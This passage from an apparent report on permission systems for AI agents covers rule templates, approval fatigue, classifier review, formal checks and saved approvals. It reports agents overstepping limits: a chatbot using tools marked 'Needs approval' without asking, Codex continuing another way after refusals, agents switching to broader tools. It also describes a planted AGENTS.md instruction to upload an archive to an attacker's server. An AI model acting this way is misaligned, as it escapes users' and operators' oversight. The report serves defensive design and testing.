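The rules blocked so little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them, with these results:

- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 run.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 to the participant, who approved 133 and refused 66.

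So 148 overreach actions ran, and a person had approved 133 of them.

It is not clear why people who had written rules approved more of what they were asked about. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious participants chose "never" and so saw fewer prompts, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if participants would have refused all 46 actions their rules settled, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still a higher share than in the other two groups. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

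Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers late and put them all in that group, which weakens the random assignment. However, the gap between rules and approval of every action was larger among the people recruited earlier, at 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and all 31 rule-writers who received a prompt for it said yes. An extra action that the user knowingly approves is arguably no longer a permission error. Approvals that contradict a participant's earlier answers are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had answered "never" to examples that matched 56 of the overreach actions they later had to decide on, and they approved 24 of these. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

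### Defaults and narrower categories

Yan's participants in effect received a template with four blanks and three permitted values for each. They filled in the blanks themselves, the categories were broad, and no expert had suggested defaults. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about templates like the shop's, where a security engineer writes the rules and a manager enters two amounts. It does suggest that if an organisation asks ordinary users to fill in the blanks, many will choose the value that postpones the decision.

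An expert could have improved on some of their choices. For reading private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Both actions that did this were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any required work. If "never" had been the default and everyone had kept it, it would have blocked 36 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, about the same as with automated review. Yan knew that the day contained no legitimate use of private data, but the author of a real template would have to guess.

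A spending limit would not have separated the ride the user wanted, which cost $35, from the travel insurance and lounge pass nobody had requested, which cost $12 and $25. Messages would have been easier to separate, because the required ones went to the dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, while one of the overreach actions was a public post. A template could allow messages to people the user has named and forbid public posts. Yan suggests testing more specific rules, since it is unclear whether people choose "ask" because the categories are too coarse or because they want to keep deciding case by case.

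Rules about consequences also need software to work out which tools "spend money" or "delete something". Yan built a prototype in which a language model labels each tool from its name, description and inputs. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. These errors did not affect the experiment, which used labels Yan had checked by hand.

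### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many permission requests tend to stop examining them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

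Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid software testers is better evidence. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, which puts a at 0.86. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. If real users behave at all similarly, it was realistic for Shi and colleagues to test Progent with every expansion approved.

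Fatigue also leads people to loosen their standing policies. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow a general interpreter such as Python, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to give an agent more access than they would have under a policy with fewer prompts.

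An approval prompt may also contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that agents show the most detail when they ask about file edits or whole plans, but that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command.

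Even a full description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed may lie elsewhere. Suppose a shop employee has to approve an €80 refund on a mixer. The prompt shows the order and the amount, but not that a colleague sent the customer a new mixer yesterday, so the employee might approve the refund by mistake. The template's author could prevent this by making the prompt list earlier refunds and replacements on the order.

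The approval threshold in the refund template also determines how many prompts the staff receive, and at the default of zero they must review every refund. If the shop makes 200 refunds a day and its staff tire as Anthropic's testers did, they are more likely to notice a suspicious €90 refund among 20 prompts than among 200. With a threshold of €50, staff might catch more of the large mistakes, but the small ones would go unchecked. The shop could test this by occasionally inserting a refund that staff should refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers.

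### How developers decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so users are probably less careful than these figures indicate.

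Of them, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 82.2% are more willing to say yes when the agent runs in an isolated environment such as a sandbox. Interviewees also described clicking through familiar prompts or skipping review when a deadline was near. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. For example, a shop learns little about where its threshold should be when an employee approves 30 refunds in a row late on a Friday.

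However, most respondents said they would never let an agent have sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator access (56.1%). Limits like these could go into a template as "never" rules from the start, which would remove some of the prompts that people are likely to approve by habit.

Refusing a request can also leave open what the agent may do instead. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told "Do not read my password file" may still look for the password elsewhere, unless the user says "do not do anything that needs my password." A monitor can enforce the first instruction with a rule about one file, but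 enforcing the second requires determining what each action depends on.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode sends most of the actions that its rules do not settle to a classifier, a language model that decides whether each one may run. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

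Anthropic ran this test, chose what to report, and published the figures to justify making auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much harmless work the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic also found serious, unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions that its safety systems had flagged, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

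Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is more candid about the classifier's weaknesses. An earlier version, tested on three sets of actions, made these errors:

| Actions tested | Number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent went too far | 52 | missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | missed 5.7% |

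The 17% figure represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Like a model that writes policies, the classifier has difficulty working out from a short request what the user has authorised.

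Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return, to make the classifier harder to manipulate. The agent therefore can't argue for a dangerous action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't check where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't determine whether a tool returned that number or the agent made it up.

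The classifier's instructions are a template. Anthropic writes the fixed part, which explains how to judge an action's effects and how to recognise the user's consent. An organisation can fill in three blanks: the systems it trusts, the actions to block, and the exceptions. All three come with cautious defaults, including more than 20 rules about what to block, and Anthropic recommends editing the defaults instead of starting from nothing. This gives users the expert defaults that Yan's participants lacked. But the blanks are filled with ordinary prose that a model interprets, so an organisation cannot prove that a forbidden action will stay blocked, whereas it could with a Progent or Cedar rule. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

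Yan's automated review did much worse than Anthropic's classifier mainly because it could not block any action. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked every uncertain action instead, no overreach actions would have run, but neither would three required actions (the ride to the airport and two deletions).

### What "ask" means in practice

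The word "ask" in a policy does not always mean that a person will decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and automated review they can barely see or control.

Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It sometimes used tools set to "Needs approval" without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the call as not needing approval. Users could not prevent this without blocking the tool. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that a permission covered, but Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions in agent mode, where it controls a remote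 browser. Codex had a separate switch for automated review, which was off by default.

These products change quickly, so some of the details may already be out of date. A template that can return "ask" should specify whether to ask the user, an administrator or a model. In the shop's case it has to be the staff, because a customer who wants a refund would approve their own request.

People also need to be able to change their answers. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allowed this only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, did not let users withdraw access to a folder within a session.

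### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn how a particular user decides and answer some of the prompts itself. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. Participants decided whether it could share specific data with specific tools, such as a passport number with a travel-booking service. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that time only.

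The researchers then combined two methods to predict these answers. A language model used the person's earlier decisions, age, education and attitude to privacy, while the second method used the choices of people with similar histories. Together they predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly. When the system answered only where it was most confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

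The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people had said yes to 69% of the requests in the data. A program that always said yes would therefore have been right 69% of the time, more often than the prediction system was when it knew nothing about the user's earlier decisions (66.9%). With decisions from one to four earlier queries, the system's accuracy rose to 77.7%. But the full system wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Its accuracy was lowest for payment details (59.1%), where mistakes could be expensive, although most of its mistakes there were refusals to share data that the user would have shared.

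Even a system that perfectly predicted a user's choices would repeat the user's mistakes. No participant made the right choice for every item of data, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little. When participants mistakenly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from these choices will learn to over-share, whereas a template's author can check a permission against what the task needs.

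Wu and colleagues also trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the participants' answers applied only once, which meant the participants wanted the assistant to ask again. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the cases that people chose to keep open.

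## How are templates tested and maintained?

A fault in a template can spread to every policy made from it, so a template needs more testing than a policy for one agent. Testing the finished policies is not enough, because a team may later enter values that nobody has tried. Before anyone fills in the blanks, the template's author should find out which actions it blocks whatever values are entered, and whether it fits the agents' work. The answers can change whenever someone changes a tool, a provider's policy or the template.

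### Proving a limit for every instance

Suppose head office wants no agent to refund more than €100 in one call, and its template contains this rule:

```
allow issue_refund when 0 < amount and amount ≤ {m}
```

If m has to lie between 0 and 100, every refund the rule allows satisfies

amount ≤ m ≤ 100.

No instance can therefore allow a refund above €100, whatever value a team picks. For more complicated rules, an SMT solver can do the work. It treats m as one more unknown and looks for values that satisfy

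0 ≤ m ≤ 100 ∧ 0 < amount ≤ m ∧ amount > 100.

There are none. Progent compares two policies with the same kind of search, but here one search covers every policy the template can produce.

Without the condition 0 ≤ m ≤ 100, the solver finds a counterexample, such as m = 500 with a refund of €300. The permitted range of m is therefore part of the security policy, even though it isn't in the rule's text, and changing it needs the same review as changing the rule. If the range is enforced only by the web form that managers fill in, a script that writes directly to the policy store can still enter 500.

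Head office can also put the ceiling in the rule itself:

```
allow issue_refund when 0 < amount and amount ≤ {m} and amount ≤ 100
```

The limit now holds for any m. But a team that enters 500 gets a limit of €100 without being told, so the range is worth checking too.

In Cedar, a fixed ceiling is the simplest option, because setting a different limit for each team means storing that limit in the agent's record. The analysis that Cutler and colleagues describe can produce counterexamples with records that do not exist yet. If the shop compared its refund template with a policy that allows nothing above €100, the solver could return a counterexample in which an agent has a €500 threshold.

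The proof covers only this template's rules. If another policy in the same policy store permits refunds up to €1,000, the agent can still issue them unless the shop adds a Cedar forbid policy for amounts over €100. As with ActGov's solver check, the result depends on the facts supplied to the rule. If the rule uses cents and the payment tool uses euros, a limit of 10,000, meant as €100, allows refunds up to €10,000.

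A template can satisfy any upper limit by blocking everything, as the refund rule does when m = 0. The author should therefore also state what every instance must allow, such as a full refund on any item that costs €20 or less. The solver would then report m = 0 as a counterexample, and the author could change the range to 20–100. AWS's open-source Cedar Analysis tools can check both whether a change grants unintended permissions and whether a new policy accidentally denies all access.

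The checking software can itself be wrong. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that small mistakes in translating policies into formulas can silently invalidate an analysis, and that testing alone rarely catches them. Cedar's developers therefore write a formal proof of correctness for each new analysis. The shop should still try a few real calls on either side of the limit, such as €100.00 and €100.01, because a proof about the rule doesn't show that the monitor is correctly connected to the payment system.

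### Withdrawing one permission at a time

A proof can't show whether an agent needs every permission its template grants. One way to find out is to withdraw a permission and see whether the agent can still do the job. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) test this on coding agents in *Aletheia*.

Many software projects include a file of instructions for agents, often called `AGENTS.md`. An attacker who can edit the file might add an instruction to upload an archive to a stranger's server. Aletheia checks whether the task needs the access that the file asks for:

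1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. For the upload, these are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all the requested permissions.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, withdraws one permission and runs the agent again on the same task with the same instructions. It does this for each permission in turn, always starting from the full set.
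4. Functional tests check the resulting program after every run.

Let C be the full set of permissions and C₋ₚ the set without permission p. Aletheia reports p as unnecessary for the task if

the run with C passes ∧ the run with C₋ₚ passes ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C).

The last condition is that the withdrawal removed some access. If the agent may read a whole folder, withdrawing its permission to read one file in it changes nothing. Testing a file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

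In tests, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and three of the 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Eighty of the harmless files came from real projects. Because there were only 85 harmless files, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Every run used the same task, renaming a function in a Python program. That task needs very little access, so an instruction to upload files or read passwords is almost certain to look unnecessary. An alarm is therefore weak evidence that a permission is unnecessary for other tasks. For example, releasing a new version requires permission to publish, which renaming a function does not. The results also show only how well Aletheia separates malicious files from harmless ones. Nobody labelled the individual permissions, so we don't know how accurately it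 finds the unnecessary ones.

To test a template this way, the shop would need many kinds of ticket, and it should remove a permission only if no ticket needs it. The tests also have to cover the whole job. If they check only that the refund arrived, the agent will pass without `send_email`, so the shop will remove that permission and customers will stop getting its emails.

Removing one permission can make another necessary. If the agent can look up an order with either `search_orders` or a tool that exports the customer database, it needs only one of them, but it does need one. The shop should remove the export tool first and then rerun the tests.

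### Allowing for variation between runs

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the researchers don't treat a failed run as proof that the agent needed the missing permission. The agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of turns. The researchers acknowledge that Aletheia's results could also differ if they repeated the experiment.

Suppose the support agent resolves 90% of a certain kind of ticket, whether or not it has a particular permission. The run with full permissions and the run without that one then both succeed with probability 0.9² = 81%, so a single comparison fails to identify the permission as unnecessary 19% of the time. Repeating the failed runs would identify most of these unnecessary permissions.

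A lucky success is harder to detect. If removing a permission lowers the success rate from 90% to 50%, a single restricted run still passes half the time. The test may label the permission unnecessary, although the agent fails five times as often without it. To avoid this, the shop has to compare success rates over many runs. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 runs with the permission and 200 without it, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. That is a lot of work for one agent's policy, but it could be reasonable for a template that 200 teams share.

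### Tightening from usage logs

Evidence is easier to get from the logs of agents already in use. AWS recommends its IAM Access Analyzer, which generates policies from the requests recorded in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log. It also advises organisations to review agents' roles every quarter and remove permissions the agents no longer need.

The difficulty is that a permission can be unused for months and still be necessary. Suppose an agent needs a permission λ times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that a log covering t years contains no use of it is

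e^(−λt).

| How often the agent needs the permission | Missing from a three-month log | Missing from a one-year log |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 78% | 37% |
| Four times a year | 37% | 2% |
| Once a month | 5% | almost never |

If the shop removes every permission that goes unused in a three-month log, it will cut most of those the agent needs once a year. Seasonal work makes this worse, since a log from April to June contains no Christmas returns. Some rare actions are also urgent. If a kettle turns out to be a fire hazard, the agent may have to refund orders that are years old, and the shop might only then discover that the permission is gone.

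A policy generated from logs can also grant permissions that the agent should not have, because logs record what the agent did, which may be more than its tasks required. Some agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment switched to a broader tool after a temporary error. If the support agent had done the same, a policy generated from its log would allow the export tool. If an attacker had hijacked the agent during the logging period, the policy might allow the attacker's calls too.

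When many agents share a template, its author can combine their logs to find permissions that each agent rarely uses. If 200 agents each need a permission once a year, three months of combined logs should contain about 50 uses, though most individual logs contain none. The author can then keep the permission in the template but require approval for each use. AWS similarly suggests having software grant elevated permissions for a single operation and then revoke them automatically. The agent can still do the rare job, but somebody may have to be available to approve it.

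### Changes made by tool developers and providers

A template can become wrong when a tool changes, even if nobody edits the template. Suppose the developers of `issue_refund` add an optional argument for the account that receives the money. The shop's rule checks only the order and the amount, so it would allow a €45 refund for the cracked kettle to go to a stranger's account. The shop could prevent this by rejecting any argument that the template doesn't mention, and by rerunning its tests whenever a tool's description changes. A new tool is less of a problem because default deny blocks it unless a wildcard in the template matches its name.

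Ready-made policies from a cloud provider can change often. According to AWS, an update to one of its managed policies affects every user, group and role that has the policy, and updates are most likely when AWS launches a service or adds operations to an existing one. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* policy dates from February 2015 and had reached version 185 by May 2026, an average of about one new version every three weeks. A customer who last reviewed the policy years ago has not reviewed much of what it now allows.

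AWS mostly adds permissions to the policy for its support service. The Chinese regions' edition of *Amazon managed policies for Amazon Web Services Support* lists three updates in the first half of 2026 that added a total of 468 permissions. Only one entry since February 2022 mentions removing any.

This policy mistakenly gained permission to read customers' stored files in December 2021. AWS (2021) reported that the permission was present for 8 hours and 35 minutes, starting at 23:48 UTC on 21 December. It said that nobody had used the permission or could have, because only a few tightly controlled systems can take on the support role and those systems have no function for opening stored files. If so, a second restriction made the mistake harmless. AWS also noted that changes to its managed policies are publicly visible and that customers can check their own access logs.

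AWS could have caught this error before release by having software reject any version of the support policy that grants permission to read stored files. AWS said it was adding safeguards against such mistakes but did not describe them. The shop could run a similar check on its own templates, using a list of permissions that no version may contain.

### Releasing a new version

An edit to a template can take a few seconds to reach the policies linked to it, according to AWS's *UpdatePolicyTemplate*. AWS's *Editing Amazon Verified Permissions policy templates* warns administrators not to break their application with an edit. They can change a template's action and conditions, but some other changes require deleting the template and creating a new one.

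For a risky change, the shop could publish version 2 as a separate template and move one team to it first. The other teams would stay on version 1, and the first team could return to it if something went wrong. To do this, the shop needs a record of which version each agent uses and which values its team entered.

Before moving anyone, the author can compare the two versions for all permitted values at once. If T₁ is the old template and T₂ the new one, no team gains a permission as long as

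A(T₂(θ)) ⊆ A(T₁(θ)) for every θ in Θ.

An update that passes this test can still stop agents from working. Suppose version 2 reads the approval threshold in cents instead of euros. The kitchenware team's value of 50 now means 50 cents, so its agent needs approval for nearly every refund. The update passes the test because the new policy allows less than the old one. To catch this, the shop has to replay past tickets under the new version and look for legitimate calls that it now blocks or holds but the old version didn't.

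### Old approvals and new denials

A correct new version of a template may have no effect on an agent if an older rule overrides it. Many agents let a user answer a permission prompt with "always allow" and save the answer as a rule. The saved rule often covers more than the call in the prompt. For example, an employee who approves one €30 refund might save a rule that allows every refund. If head office later forbids refunds on disputed orders, whether the agent can still issue them depends on which rule its software puts first.

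Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *When Answering Is Administering*, found that saved approvals can override an operator's denials in some coding agents. This happened in two of the four agents they examined for it. In a third, the denial held, but a saved approval loosened the agent's sandbox. The researchers prove that saving approvals is safe for the permission check if the software does one of two things:

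- It ranks every saved approval at or below every denial, with ties going to the denial.
- It saves only the exact call that the user approved.

They also ran 5,000 simulations of agents with random rules for each design. When saved approvals covered more than the approved call and the most recent rule took precedence, the operator lost a restriction in 2,567 runs. The operator lost no restrictions under either of the two safe designs. The simulation supports the proof but doesn't estimate how often operators lose restrictions in practice.

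For an organisation that updates its templates, ranking denials above saved approvals is the better choice. Saving only the exact call that was approved prevents approvals from overriding existing denials, because the software would not have asked for approval of a call that a denial covered, but it does not prevent them from overriding denials that head office adds later. If saved approvals rank higher, last year's approval of a refund on order 4402 still applies after head office forbids refunds on that order.

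Ranking denials first helps only while the denials remain. Fei and colleagues found that some agents also let whoever answers a prompt change the operator's rules. In their tests, denials in settings that only an administrator controls stayed in force. They also recommend recording who wrote each rule. Without that record, an administrator who removes an add-on cannot tell its rules from identical ones that the operator wrote. The shop could also record the template version, which would make leftover rules from old versions easy to find.

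The rule that refusals are decided before anything else is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists an old "always allow" overriding a newer denial as a fault to test for. Joshi recommends trying every combination of rule, permission mode and add-on response, and checking that the strictest refusal always wins. Saved approvals should be in a file that the agent's model cannot write to. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to software he had built himself, 11 items held, 14 failed and five went untested. Deciding refusals first was among the items that failed.
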